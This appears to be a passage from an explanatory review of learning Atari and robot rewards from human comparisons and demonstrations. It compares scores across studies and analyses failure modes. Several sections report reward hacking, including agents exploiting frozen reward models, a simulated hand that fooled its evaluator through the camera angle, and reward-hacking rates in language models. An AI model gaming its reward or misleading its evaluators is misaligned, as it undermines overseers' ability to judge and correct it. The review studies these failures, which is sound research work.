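Another test replaced clips with single frames, but only on the robot tasks. With 700 synthetic comparisons, single frames gave much worse results than clips, and the team would have needed many more comparisons to make up the difference. They did not repeat the test on Atari because the Atari reward model already takes several frames as input. Their only evidence from Atari is a remark that people often found longer clips easier to compare because those clips show more context.

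### Nine games with demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues gave their agents recorded games by an expert human player as well as comparisons. They kept six of the seven games, leaving out Space Invaders because they had no recordings of it. They added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, in which an agent has to explore for a long time before it scores any points.

Each agent trained for 50 million agent steps with 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 or 1,133 comparisons. Even the largest number covers very little of the agent's play. Each comparison shows two clips of 25 steps, so 6,800 comparisons cover at most

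$$6{,}800 \times 2 \times 25 = 340{,}000 \text{ steps},$$

or 0.68% of the total. The smallest covers about 0.11%.

The next table compares the learned-reward agents with agents of the same type trained on the true reward with the same demonstrations. The learned-reward agents had 6,800 comparisons from the synthetic oracle and 1,000 that the system generated from the demonstrations.

| Game | Demonstrator's average | Agent with learned reward | Agent with true reward |
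|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

The agent trained on the learned reward outscored the one trained on the true reward in Pong and Private Eye. It scored 60 to 80 per cent as much in BeamRider, Enduro, Montezuma's Revenge and Q\*bert. It did much worse in Hero and Breakout, and in Seaquest it reached only 4 per cent. Ibarz and colleagues point out that the comparison is uneven, because the other agent received the true reward at every step. They say that an agent that received it at only 1 per cent of steps would do very poorly, but they do not report those results.

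The paper calls the Pong and Enduro results superhuman because the agents beat the demonstrator's best games, which scored 0 in Pong and 803 in Enduro. The demonstrator was weak at Pong, losing by eight points on average, but the agent's score of 19 also exceeds the usual human reference of 14.6.

The agent did poorly in Seaquest because it never learned to surface the submarine for air. The team hid the ends of games, so running out of air brought only a small penalty, and the agent could more than make up for it by shooting enemies for longer. The reward model also didn't learn from the comparisons how much more valuable it is to bring a full load of divers to the surface than to shoot another enemy.

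### The same reward network with a different agent

Ibarz and colleagues also trained agents without demonstrations and compared their scores with those from 2017. The reward networks were nearly the same, but Ibarz and colleagues used a DQN, while the 2017 team used an actor-critic agent, which adjusts its policy directly from recent play. All the scores below are from agents trained with synthetic comparisons.

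| Game | DQN, 6,800 comparisons | DQN, 3,400 | Actor-critic, 5,500 | Actor-critic, 3,300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 3,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 100 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,600 | 1,400 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Q\*bert | 5,800 | 7,800 | 13,000 | 5,000 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 800 | 1,200 | 800 |

In BeamRider, Breakout and Enduro, the choice of agent affected scores more than the number of comparisons did. The Enduro scores help explain why human comparisons worked better than synthetic ones in that game in 2017. The DQN scored 1,600 with the same kind of synthetic comparisons that left the actor-critic agent at zero, so the comparisons contained enough information to learn the game. The actor-critic agent's main problem was exploration, and the human contractors helped it by rewarding partial progress.

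More comparisons did not always raise scores. The DQN scored lower in BeamRider and Q\*bert with 6,800 comparisons than with 3,400. A low game score therefore does not by itself show that the reward model was bad, and a high score may be due in large part to the agent.

### What demonstrations add

Without demonstrations, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, however many comparisons they received. Both games award points so rarely that an untrained agent hardly ever scores. Nearly every comparison is therefore a tie, and the reward model learns almost nothing about what is valuable. The agent then has no useful reward to guide its exploration, so its next clips rarely show scoring either.

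Demonstrations break this circle by first teaching the agent to imitate the expert. An additional loss trains it to value the expert's action above every other action by a fixed margin. The agent then plays the game to produce the first clips for comparison. Even rough imitation takes it to parts of the game that random play would not reach. The expert's recordings also stay in the agent's memory throughout training, so it keeps learning from them.

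The reward model can also learn from the demonstrations. The system pairs each of the 1,000 clips in the first 500 comparisons with a random clip from the demonstrations and labels the expert's clip as better. This adds 1,000 comparisons without further human labeling. They were essential in Private Eye, where, without them, agents trained on demonstrations and ordinary comparisons did much worse than agents that only imitated the expert. They also raised scores in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge. They hurt performance in Breakout because the expert never used the best strategy, tunneling through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it.

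In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with the learned reward scored 3,000 points, less than a tenth of the expert's average. The agent with the true reward scored only 4,640, so the reward model cannot account for most of the shortfall. Both kinds of agent also depended heavily on imitation in this game. When Ibarz and colleagues gradually removed the imitation loss during training with a learned reward, scores fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

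Demonstrations take little human time. At 15 agent steps per second, the five recorded games of Montezuma's Revenge amount to about 20 minutes of play and the five of Private Eye to about 12. Making 6,800 comparisons takes about nine hours at the team's estimate of 750 an hour. The team found that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance, and that even a fifth of the demonstrations, usually a single game, improved scores significantly.

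In the other games, demonstrations mattered less, except in Q\*bert and Hero, where they helped a lot. They lowered scores in Enduro because the expert played it relatively badly and the agent kept trying to imitate the expert. According to the paper's discussion of the results, agents that used both demonstrations and comparisons beat pure imitation in eight of the nine games, all but Private Eye, although the abstract gives the number as seven.

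Ibarz and colleagues repeated the version with demonstrations, this time with human annotators in place of the oracle, and did one run for each combination of game and number of comparisons. Agents trained on human comparisons did better than those trained on the oracle's only in BeamRider. Results were similar in most games, but human comparisons gave clearly worse results in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, partly because the annotators favored things that the games do not reward.

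### T-REX: ranking whole games

In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) tried to learn an Atari reward from much less feedback. Their method, T-REX, starts from 12 recorded games ranked from worst to best. The reward model takes only observations as input and is almost identical to the 2017 network. They again hid the score.

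Twelve ranked games give $12 \times 11 / 2 = 66$ pairs, far too few to train a network directly. T-REX therefore takes excerpts of 50 to 100 observations from the games and forms thousands of pairs from them. It always labels the excerpt from the higher-ranked game as the better one and trains on these labels with the Bradley–Terry model, as before.

An excerpt's label can easily be wrong because it comes from the rank of the whole game, which may not match the quality of play in that excerpt. In the 2017 clip comparisons, by contrast, people judged only what happened inside each clip. Brown and colleagues reduced the problem by starting the excerpt from the better game at the same point as the other excerpt or later. This avoids comparing the end of a bad game with the opening of a good one, and encourages the reward model to give higher rewards as the game progresses.

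Christiano and colleagues kept collecting human comparisons of the agent's newest behaviour as it trained, while T-REX collects all its rankings before training starts. T-REX therefore needs no human supervision during training, but this also means that nobody can correct the reward model if the agent finds a flaw in it.

In the main experiment, agents at different stages of training on the true score played the 12 games, and Brown and colleagues ranked the games by that score. In a second experiment, they showed pairs of these games to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and took the majority of six answers for each pair. The table gives the resulting scores and how often the majority agreed with the true ranking.

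| Game | Best recorded game | T-REX, ranked by score | T-REX, ranked by people | Agreement with true ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

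T-REX outscored the best recorded play in seven of the eight games when trained on true rankings, and in five when trained on human rankings. A method that imitates its examples is unlikely to do this. T-REX learns from the rankings what separates better play from worse, and the agent can then go further in the same direction. The agent failed at Enduro with human rankings, which were right only 59 per cent of the time, little better than guessing.

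The scores somewhat overstate how well the agents usually played, because each is the best of three runs. The very high Q\*bert score is also weak evidence that the reward model learned how the game is scored. Its predictions matched the true score poorly on games it had not seen, and the agent earned its points by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the pyramid, which none of the recorded agents had done. In Pong, the reward model came to assign higher reward to long games with no clear winner.

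Brown and colleagues reported higher scores for T-REX than for the 2018 system in Breakout, Q\*bert and Seaquest, although T-REX learned from much worse recorded games. They state that the 2018 agents used 3,400 comparisons, but Ibarz and colleagues report the same scores for 6,800. The two teams also used different agents, so the result does not show that ranking whole games is the better kind of feedback.

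T-REX also learned from games played by human novices, which the team ranked by score. It beat the best novice in Q\*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but not in Ms Pacman or in Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored zero. *SPLASH!* (2025) attributes such failures in long games to the difficulty of the tasks and of comparing different sections of a long game. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) constructs a small, artificial one-step problem in which every reward that fits the rankings best leads to a bad policy, showing that fitting rankings well doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

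### Repeating the experiment

*Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (Rahtz, 2018) describes an independent attempt to reproduce the 2017 system. Rahtz expected the side project to take three months, but it took eight. The computing cost about $850, compared with the $25 that Christiano and colleagues quoted for a single run.

Much of this time went into finding errors that were hard to notice. A mistake in scaling the rewards and pixels took a couple of months to find because the reward model still predicted comparisons well. Later, Rahtz corrected an error in the dropout code, and the agent stopped learning even though the reward model's accuracy looked unchanged. Evidently, a reward model's accuracy on comparisons is a poor guide to whether an agent can learn from it. Results also depended on luck. On a toy task of moving a dot to the centre of a square, settings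 that had worked once succeeded in only one of three further runs.

The finished system learned Pong from synthetic comparisons, and from human comparisons it learned to keep level with the other cars in Enduro. The Enduro agent took about two and a half hours, including an hour to collect the first 500 comparisons, according to Rahtz's code repository. Rahtz had shortened the game so that the weather never changed, which avoided the problem with backgrounds. The system worked without several parts of the original method, including the ensemble, the L2 penalty, the declining rate of questions and the allowance for random answers.

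Rahtz also questioned what the Enduro result proves. By the end, the comparisons covered nearly every position the car could take on the road, so the reward model may have memorised which positions were good, and a much simpler method might have done just as well.

### Newer scores

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have rerun the 2017 or 2018 experiments with the same reward network and a modern agent. A rerun would be useful because agents that train on the true score have improved so much. In Breakout, the 2018 agent trained on the true score reached 310. *Interpretable experiential learning based on state history and global feedback* (2026) reports scores of 837 to 864, the maximum, for R2D2, a recurrent agent from 2019. The old tables therefore do not show how much a learned reward would hold back a modern agent.

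In *OPRIDE*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report newer Atari scores for an agent trained on human comparisons. They recruited 15 people with gaming experience, who each made 50 comparisons per game, or 750 per game altogether. The agent scored 17.8 in Pong, 257 in Breakout, 13,535 in Q\*bert, 3,478 in Seaquest and 427 in Asterix. The first three scores exceed the human reference scores, but the last two are far below the reference scores of 42,055 for Seaquest and 8,503 for Asterix.

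OPRIDE differs from the 2017 system in both its reward model and how its agent learns. A convolutional encoder turns the screens into features, and a Transformer uses them to predict the reward. The agent learns offline, from a fixed collection of recorded play, rather than by playing the game. Its scores therefore depend partly on how good the recorded play is, so comparing them directly with those of the 2017 and 2018 agents would be misleading.

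Yang and colleagues compared OPRIDE with a method that selects clips for comparison where several reward models disagree, much as Christiano and colleagues did. That method scored 126 in Breakout, about half of OPRIDE's score, and 7,925 in Q\*bert, about three fifths of OPRIDE's score. OPRIDE instead selects clips for which its estimates of long-term value disagree, which focuses the comparisons on differences that could change the agent's policy. It also gives less weight to future rewards where those estimates are uncertain, so the Atari scores alone don't show how much of the gain came from selecting better clips.

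## How pixel reward models fail

Ibarz and colleagues distinguish four possible reasons why an agent trained on a learned reward plays badly. The reward model may not fit the comparisons, or the agent may not maximise the predicted reward. Some of the annotator's answers may be mistakes, or the annotator may want something other than a high score.

The synthetic oracle compares clips by game score and makes no mistakes, so if an agent trained with it fails, the likely cause is the reward model's fit or the agent itself. The labels are the likely problem if an agent plays a game well with the oracle but badly with human comparisons.

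### Comparing predicted and true reward

The average comparison loss has a floor that depends on the share of ties. The loss on a tie is at least 0.69, while the loss on a clear preference can come close to zero. If 80 per cent of the comparisons are ties, the average loss cannot fall below about 0.55. Ibarz and colleagues found that the loss was fairly close to its floor in BeamRider, Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, 50 to 100 per cent above it in Hero, Q\*bert and Seaquest, and more than four times the floor in Enduro.

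Yet the agent learned Enduro well. Points accumulate continuously, so the oracle often prefers one of two nearly identical clips because of a single point. The reward model missed many of these small differences but learned the important events, such as crashes. Ties are also rare in Enduro, so the floor is low and the ratio makes the reward model look worse than it is.

A more direct check compares the predicted reward with the true one. Ibarz and colleagues took an agent and its reward model from a successful run, stopped training both, and let the agent play. They summed each reward over stretches of 25 agent steps (the length of a clip) and 1,000 steps (a little over a minute), then plotted predicted against true reward, with one dot per stretch. If the two rewards differ only by a constant and a scale factor, the dots form a straight line.

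With synthetic comparisons, the dots generally lay close to a line, especially for the long stretches. This difference is probably partly because a reward predicted half a second too early can land in the wrong 25-step stretch but rarely changes the total for a whole minute.

In Enduro, human comparisons also produced a well-aligned reward model. In Q\*bert, the human-trained model's rewards over 25 steps did not distinguish covering one tile from covering two, but they aligned well over 1,000 steps. Hero showed a similar pattern. In Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, the human-trained models did not align with the score. The same network had learned these games' rewards from the oracle, so the misalignment must come from what the people preferred or from their mistakes.

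The plots have two limitations. The synthetic results come from the best of several runs, but each game had only one human run. The dots also show only the play of an agent trained with that reward model, so a straight line does not show how the model would score unfamiliar behaviour.

### Agents that outgrow their labels

In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all 5,000 synthetic comparisons at the start of training, so the comparisons covered only early play. In Pong, some of the resulting agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and their rallies repeated the same sequence of events indefinitely.

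According to the team, this happens because the agent's play changes during training, so the early clips teach the reward model only part of the true reward. In Pong, a game ends when one side reaches 21 points, and a random agent loses by 20.7 on average, so it wins about one point every three games while losing more than 60. Its clips contain plenty of evidence that losing a point is bad but almost none that winning one is good. Under the resulting reward model, an endless rally is close to the best the agent can do.

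In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from the best run with the full 6,800 comparisons and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward models had kept learning, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The frozen model had already learned from the play of a fairly skilled agent, which should have made the task easier.

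In those three games the new agent's predicted reward rose dramatically while its score collapsed, which is reward hacking. Ibarz and colleagues connect this to the loose alignment over short stretches, because an agent can exploit a slightly mistimed reward by triggering it repeatedly. The published curves show one run per game.

The reward model worked for one agent and failed for the next because its comparisons covered only the first agent's play. The new agent learned by a different route and reached situations where nobody had checked the model's predictions. Reinforcement learning makes this worse than ordinary prediction error because it steers the agent towards behaviour whose reward the model overestimates.

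### Why continued labelling helped, and its limits

When labelling continues, an exploit soon appears in the clips. The annotator rates it as worse than ordinary play, so the next refit lowers its predicted reward and the agent becomes less likely to repeat it. Ibarz and colleagues compare this to adversarial training, in which a network learns from examples chosen to make it fail. They still saw scores fall temporarily while predicted reward rose, particularly when labels were noisy, but found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models.

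New comparisons correct a common exploit faster than a rare one. Near the end of training, about five comparisons arrived in each round of 100,000 steps. The system chose clips at random, so an exploit filling half of the agent's play would appear in three quarters of the new comparisons, while one filling 1 per cent would appear in about one comparison every ten rounds. The allowance for random answers also slows the repair, because it reduces the effect of answers that contradict a confident prediction.

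Labelling also corrects only the errors that the annotator notices. DeepMind (2020) describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead hovered between the object and the camera, which misled the human evaluator. More comparisons from the same camera angle would have reinforced this behaviour.

The Atari experiments therefore show that continued labelling kept pace with these agents, but not that it would keep pace with stronger ones, which might find exploits that are rarer, harder to see or more damaging before anyone labels them. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied how an agent's ability affects reward hacking, using nine hand-written flawed rewards. As they enlarged the agent's network, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of these it fell abruptly at a certain size. In a traffic simulation,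 for example, larger networks learned to stop a car from merging onto a motorway, which raised the average speed but left the waiting car stuck and lengthened the average commute.

Results on Atari were mixed. In Riverraid, where the player flies a plane up a river, one flawed reward function rewarded the agent for surviving and for not shooting. Larger networks flew better and scored more points, although some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level. With another flawed reward function, which penalised jerky movement too little, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that optimising an imperfect reward eventually lowers the true reward with high probability in a wide range of environments.

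Newer evidence on more capable systems comes mostly from language models. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found reward hacking in a coding environment only in models above a certain size. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites exploit rates of 0.6 per cent for the language model DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9 per cent for a version trained further with reinforcement learning, but does not infer a general effect of scale from comparisons between models. None of this work tests whether continuing to collect human comparisons of video clips would keep a stronger Atari agent from exploiting its reward model, and that question remains open.

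### When people reward the wrong thing

In Pong and Breakout, the 2018 annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. Agents trained on their feedback learned to drop the ball sometimes, because the next one was easy to hit. The learned reward penalised lost points too little to discourage this.

Short clips make this kind of preference likely. When neither clip contains a point, a person will naturally pick one with a successful hit over one with an idle paddle. The 2017 instructions for Breakout listed hitting the ball with the paddle ahead of breaking blocks, but the Pong instructions mentioned only getting the ball past a paddle, so instructions like these cannot explain the preference in both games.

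In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator penalized deaths, although the game's score does not. The agent became passive, since a character that hardly moves rarely dies. A teacher might reasonably tell a human player to avoid dying too, but the player would also know that the goal is to explore the temple and collect treasure.

Annotators also tried to encourage exploration by preferring clips in which the agent seemed to head in a promising direction. Ibarz and colleagues found that this produced "reward pits", places where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour. Suppose the reward model gives 1 for every step towards a ladder and 0 for every step away. The agent can earn 10 by taking ten steps towards the ladder and ten steps back, then repeat this without ever climbing. If each step away earned −1 instead, the round trip would total 0 and the agent would gain nothing by repeating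 it.

The same tendency to reward partial progress had helped in Enduro in 2017. Progress towards overtaking a car usually leads to overtaking it, and the agent can't easily collect the reward by going back and forth. Whether such human guidance helps seems to depend on whether the agent can collect the intermediate reward without finishing the task.

### Mistaken labels

Ibarz and colleagues made the synthetic oracle give wrong answers at set rates to separate the effect of mistakes from the effect of differing goals. Errors at the human rate of 5 to 10 per cent had little effect in most games but did serious harm in Montezuma's Revenge.

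A likely reason is that points are rare. Suppose that only 3 per cent of 6,800 comparisons, or about 200, involve any difference in points. If the annotator also wrongly prefers one clip in 5 per cent of the ties, the reward model receives about 330 false preferences, which is more than the number of informative ones.

Real annotators probably make more mistakes on pairs of clips that are harder to judge. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, simulated annotators whose errors depend on what the clips show. One type of annotator erred more often when two clips were similar, and another when the movements differed greatly in force. A third erred where the reward model was least certain, and hybrid types combined these patterns. The main experiments used three simulated walking and running robots, with 10 to 40 per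 cent of the answers wrong and five runs per setting.

The agents were trained with RIME, which looks for wrong answers by checking which ones contradict the reward model's predictions. RIME was designed for random errors. At an error rate of 10 per cent, patterned errors led to lower returns than random ones in 20 of 24 comparisons. On the running robot, at an error rate of 40 per cent, the average return was 309 with random errors and 0.04 with errors based on a hybrid of similarity and uncertainty.

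RIME has difficulty detecting a wrong answer about a pair on which the reward model is undecided, because the answer does not contradict a strong prediction. Methods without an error filter often did better than RIME. However, errors tied to the force of movement were often easier to handle than random ones, and returns varied widely between runs.

Li and colleagues also used vision-language models, which take images and text as input, to annotate comparisons. On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, a small model answered 46 per cent of comparisons wrongly, but the agent still achieved a return of −201. With random errors at the same rate, the return was −2,237. Most of the model's mistakes were on nearly identical images, where a wrong answer matters little.

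An error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how much harm the errors do. The Atari systems assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, whatever the clips show, and nobody appears to have measured how the contractors' mistakes depended on the clips. The 2026 experiments used simulated robots, so their numbers do not apply directly to Atari.

### Large and small rewards

Comparisons convey the order of two rewards much better than their size. Ibarz and colleagues point out that a clip worth 10 points gets the same label whether it is compared with one worth 11 or one worth 100. The reward model can learn the difference between 11 and 100 only from other comparisons that link the two amounts.

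Suppose a small event is worth 10 points and a large one 100. Comparing a clip of one small event with a clip of one large event shows only that the large event is worth more. If a clip with three small events loses to a clip with one large event, the large event must be worth more than three small ones. Showing that it is worth more than nine would require a clip with nine small events, which is unlikely in 1.7 seconds.

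Under the Bradley–Terry model, inconsistent answers could supply some of the missing information, because people choose the better clip more often when the difference in total reward is larger. A person would choose it 73 per cent of the time if the totals differed by 1, and 95 per cent of the time if they differed by 3. The oracle always chooses the clip with the higher score, so its answers don't show how large the difference is.

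This helps explain why the Seaquest agents undervalued bringing divers to the surface. Their failure to surface for air comes down to simple arithmetic. Let $c$ be the penalty that replaced the end of a game, $k$ the number of steps a trip to the surface takes, and $r$ the average reward per step from shooting enemies. If a trip for air earns nothing itself, it pays only when

$$c > k r.$$

If the submarine hits an enemy every 15 steps and a trip to the surface takes 75 steps, each trip means five fewer hits. If the penalty for staying down is smaller than the reward for five hits, staying down is the better choice.

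More accurate labels would not have fixed this. An agent could maximise a perfectly learned version of the oracle's reward and still suffocate, because the penalty was smaller than what a real player loses when the game ends. The problem was how the experiment replaced the end of the game, which the usual four causes do not quite cover.

### What the networks respond to

A reward model can predict well for the wrong reason. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, looked for such cases by testing which parts of the screen affect the prediction. They trained convolutional reward models on stacks of four Atari frames, using the true reward instead of comparisons, so labelling errors and human goals could not affect the results.

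Blurring one region of the screen at a time showed how much each region affected the predicted reward. In Breakout, the ball's position mattered most, which makes sense because the agent scores when the ball hits a brick. In Seaquest, the score display mattered most because the game updates it in the same step as the reward, so the network only has to detect that the digits have changed. Breakout updates the display one step later, too late for the network to use it.

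To check whether the reward models relied on the on-screen score, Michaud and colleagues removed it without retraining the models. The Breakout predictions stayed the same, while the Seaquest predictions became very noisy. The researchers then trained agents with and without the visible score.

| Game | Score display | Return with true reward | Return with learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Visible | 360.3 | 141.9 |
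| Breakout | Removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest | Visible | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest | Removed | 934 | 540 |

Removing the score lowered every return, even for agents trained on the true reward. In Seaquest, the learned-reward agent reached 41 per cent of the true-reward agent's return with the score visible and 58 per cent without it. The reward model could still train an agent to some extent after losing its main source of information. The results support masking the score, but they also show that a change in the reward model's predictions does not reliably mean that the agent's behaviour will change.

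In a simpler example, an agent in a grid world earned 1 for reaching a goal square and 0 otherwise. The reward model learned to predict 1 whenever no goal was visible. This matched the true reward throughout training because the agent hid the goal by standing on it. When Michaud and colleagues removed the goal from the image, the model predicted nearly 1. When they added a second goal, it predicted about 0 even as the agent reached one of them.

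An agent trained on this faulty reward in a world with two goals still performed almost as well as one trained on the true reward, because the predicted reward was higher when the agent reached a goal than when it stood elsewhere. Michaud and colleagues note that the reward would fail badly if the world contained an object that destroyed the goals, since the agent would seek out that object.

Heat maps of this kind can mislead. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested explanations that researchers had drawn from such maps for Atari agents, and concluded that the maps are better for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. The evidence for the Seaquest finding is stronger than a heat map alone because Michaud and colleagues then removed the score and observed the result.

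### Accurate on comparisons, wrong as a goal

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues studied spurious features in reward models trained on comparisons. Their tasks used simulated robots, and the reward model received measurements such as positions and speeds, not pixels. They recorded 324 runs of an expert policy that acted at random for varying shares of the time, and used the true reward to label all 52,326 possible pairs. Each result averages three training runs.

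| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reward models predicted new comparisons well, but agents trained on them performed poorly. To find out whether reinforcement learning was at fault, Tien and colleagues used the learned reward to score both the poor agent and one trained on the true reward. In the reaching task, the poor agent scored 45.0 and the good one 3.4, so reinforcement learning had succeeded in maximising the learned reward, but that reward was wrong. In a running task with the largest set of comparisons, the good agent scored higher on the learned reward, which pointed to a failure of reinforcement learning instead.

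The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. In the recorded training runs, joint speed was slightly correlated with high reward, so the reward model gave a small bonus for speed. The agent could then raise its predicted reward by spinning far faster than in any of those runs. The feeding robot's reward model had learned that moving the spoon forwards is good, because nearly every recorded run approached the mouth from the front. As a result, the agent moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

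Removing the measurements that had no effect on the true reward greatly improved the reaching robot. It did not help with feeding, because the misleading measurement there was the distance from spoon to mouth, which the reward model needed. Pixel inputs have no separate measurements to remove. Masking the score removes one known shortcut, but a designer cannot delete every background or object that happens to accompany success.

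Labelling errors made the problem worse while accuracy stayed high. Some reward models with 99.5 per cent accuracy on held-out comparisons produced worse agents than models with 98.5 per cent. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the agent for straying from the kind of behaviour in the recorded runs, but this did not help.

In a preliminary experiment, they added comparisons of the agent's latest behaviour over 50 rounds, but performance remained poor. In the Atari experiments, by contrast, continued labelling prevented lasting reward hacking. Continued labelling is therefore not always enough. The experiments differed in their tasks, inputs and feedback, with robot labels covering whole runs and Atari labels covering short clips, so the results do not show which difference mattered.

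Missing information caused an even larger failure. Tien and colleagues withheld the food's position from the feeding robot's reward model. The success rate fell from 97.3 to 4.0 per cent, as the agent brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way. An agent with the same limited observations but the true reward succeeded 99.0 per cent of the time. The reward model therefore needed the food's position to learn what counted as feeding, even though the agent could feed the patient without it. A stack of four frames can also leave out necessary information if it appeared only in earlier frames.

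## When a few frames do not determine the reward

Christiano and colleagues assumed that four observations are enough to determine the reward in Atari. In a footnote, they suggested a recurrent network for environments where four are not enough, but they did not build one.

If the reward depends on something that happened before the four frames the model sees, the model cannot predict it reliably, even with more data. It gives the same output for the same four frames, regardless of what came before them.

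### Two histories, one frame stack

A game might reward the agent for reaching treasure only if it has already picked up a key, without showing on screen whether it is carrying the key. In one run, the agent picks up the key, walks for three seconds and touches the treasure. In another, it follows the same final path to the treasure but never picks up the key. Three seconds is 45 agent steps, so the pickup is no longer in the frame stack, and the last four screens of the two runs are identical. The first run should get a reward of 1 and the second a reward of 0, but the reward model receives only those four screens and has to give both the same reward. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) introduces a task of this kind, although the agent there observes its position on a map instead of a screen.

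A clip long enough to show both events does not solve the problem, because the reward model still scores each stack of frames separately and adds the scores. Let $k$ be the reward it predicts for picking up the key and $g$ the reward it predicts for touching the treasure, and suppose it predicts zero for everything else.

| Clip | True total | Predicted total |
|---|---|---|
| Neither event | 0 | 0 |
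| Key only | 0 | $k$ |
| Treasure only | 0 | $g$ |
| Key, then treasure | 1 | $k + g$ |

The first three clips should have equal total reward, which requires $k = g = 0$, but then the fourth clip also has zero reward. If the synthetic oracle compares each of the six possible pairs once, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when $k$ and $g$ are both about 1.3. The reward model then gives treasure without the key a 78 per cent chance of beating an idle clip, though the two should tie. An agent could collect about 1.3 per visit to the treasure without ever fetching the key. The sum also ignores order, so touching the treasure before picking up the key would earn as much as touching it afterwards. A network that remembered the key could avoid both errors by predicting a reward at the treasure only when the agent has the key.

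The simplest remedy is a longer stack, but reaching back ten seconds takes 150 screens, or about 1.06 million numbers instead of the 28,224 in four screens. *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025) gives the example of a T-shaped maze, a standard memory test in which a signal at the start shows the agent which way to turn at the far end. For a corridor of length $L$, the stack must hold $L + 2$ observations. The paper proposes that the agent learn which observation to discard, instead of always discarding the oldest, so that a short stack can keep the signal.

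### The game's past and the viewer's memory

The key is part of the game's state, but the reward model's input leaves it out. Early and colleagues describe another way that reward can depend on the past, which is that what people have already seen can change how they judge the next moment. They may want things to happen in a particular order, or an early event may put them in a bad mood. They may also remember the end of a clip better than its beginning.

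The standard reward model adds up the predicted rewards in a clip without regard to when they occur. Suppose two Breakout clips are alike except that a brick breaks at step 3 in one and at step 24 in the other. Their predicted totals are equal, so the model predicts a tie, while a viewer who remembers the ending best would choose the second. Christiano and colleagues note that this sum assumes people are indifferent to when things happen within a clip, and that weighting later events differently would also have been reasonable.

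It is unclear whether a reward model should learn everything that influences a viewer's comparisons. If the viewer wants events to happen in the right order, that preference is part of the goal. But remembering the end of a clip better than the rest is closer to a measurement error, and an event's position within a clip means nothing when the agent plays continuously. A network with memory could fit both effects, and the comparisons alone are not enough to tell them apart.

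Clip length limits what people can teach a network, even one with perfect memory. If the agent picked up the key before the clip began, the person judging the clip cannot see that it did. The 2017 contractors also had instructions to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. Their comparisons could therefore teach the network to use at most the past 1.7 seconds, unless the screen still showed some trace of an earlier event. The synthetic oracle reads the true reward, so it would credit the treasure correctly even if the agent had found the key a minute earlier. An experiment with the oracle can thus make a long memory look more useful than it would be with human judges who watch short clips.

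### Replacing the frame stack in an Atari agent

Early evidence that a recurrent network can substitute for a frame stack on Atari comes from agents, not reward models. In *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, Hausknecht and Stone (2015) replaced the DQN agent's first fully connected layer with an LSTM of the same size and gave the agent one screen at a time instead of four.

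The full state of an Atari game is the 128 bytes in the console's memory. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* reports that none of the 49 games in the usual test set appeared to be partially observable once a player had the last four frames. To create a game that required remembering more frames, the paper introduced Flickering Pong, which blanks out each screen with probability one half. A player needs at least two visible screens to see which way the ball is moving. Four screens include at least two visible ones 69 per cent of the time, and ten screens do so 99 per cent of the time.

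The recurrent agent played Flickering Pong well with one screen as input at each step. Some units in its LSTM responded to events that no single screen reveals, such as the agent missing the ball or the ball bouncing off a paddle.

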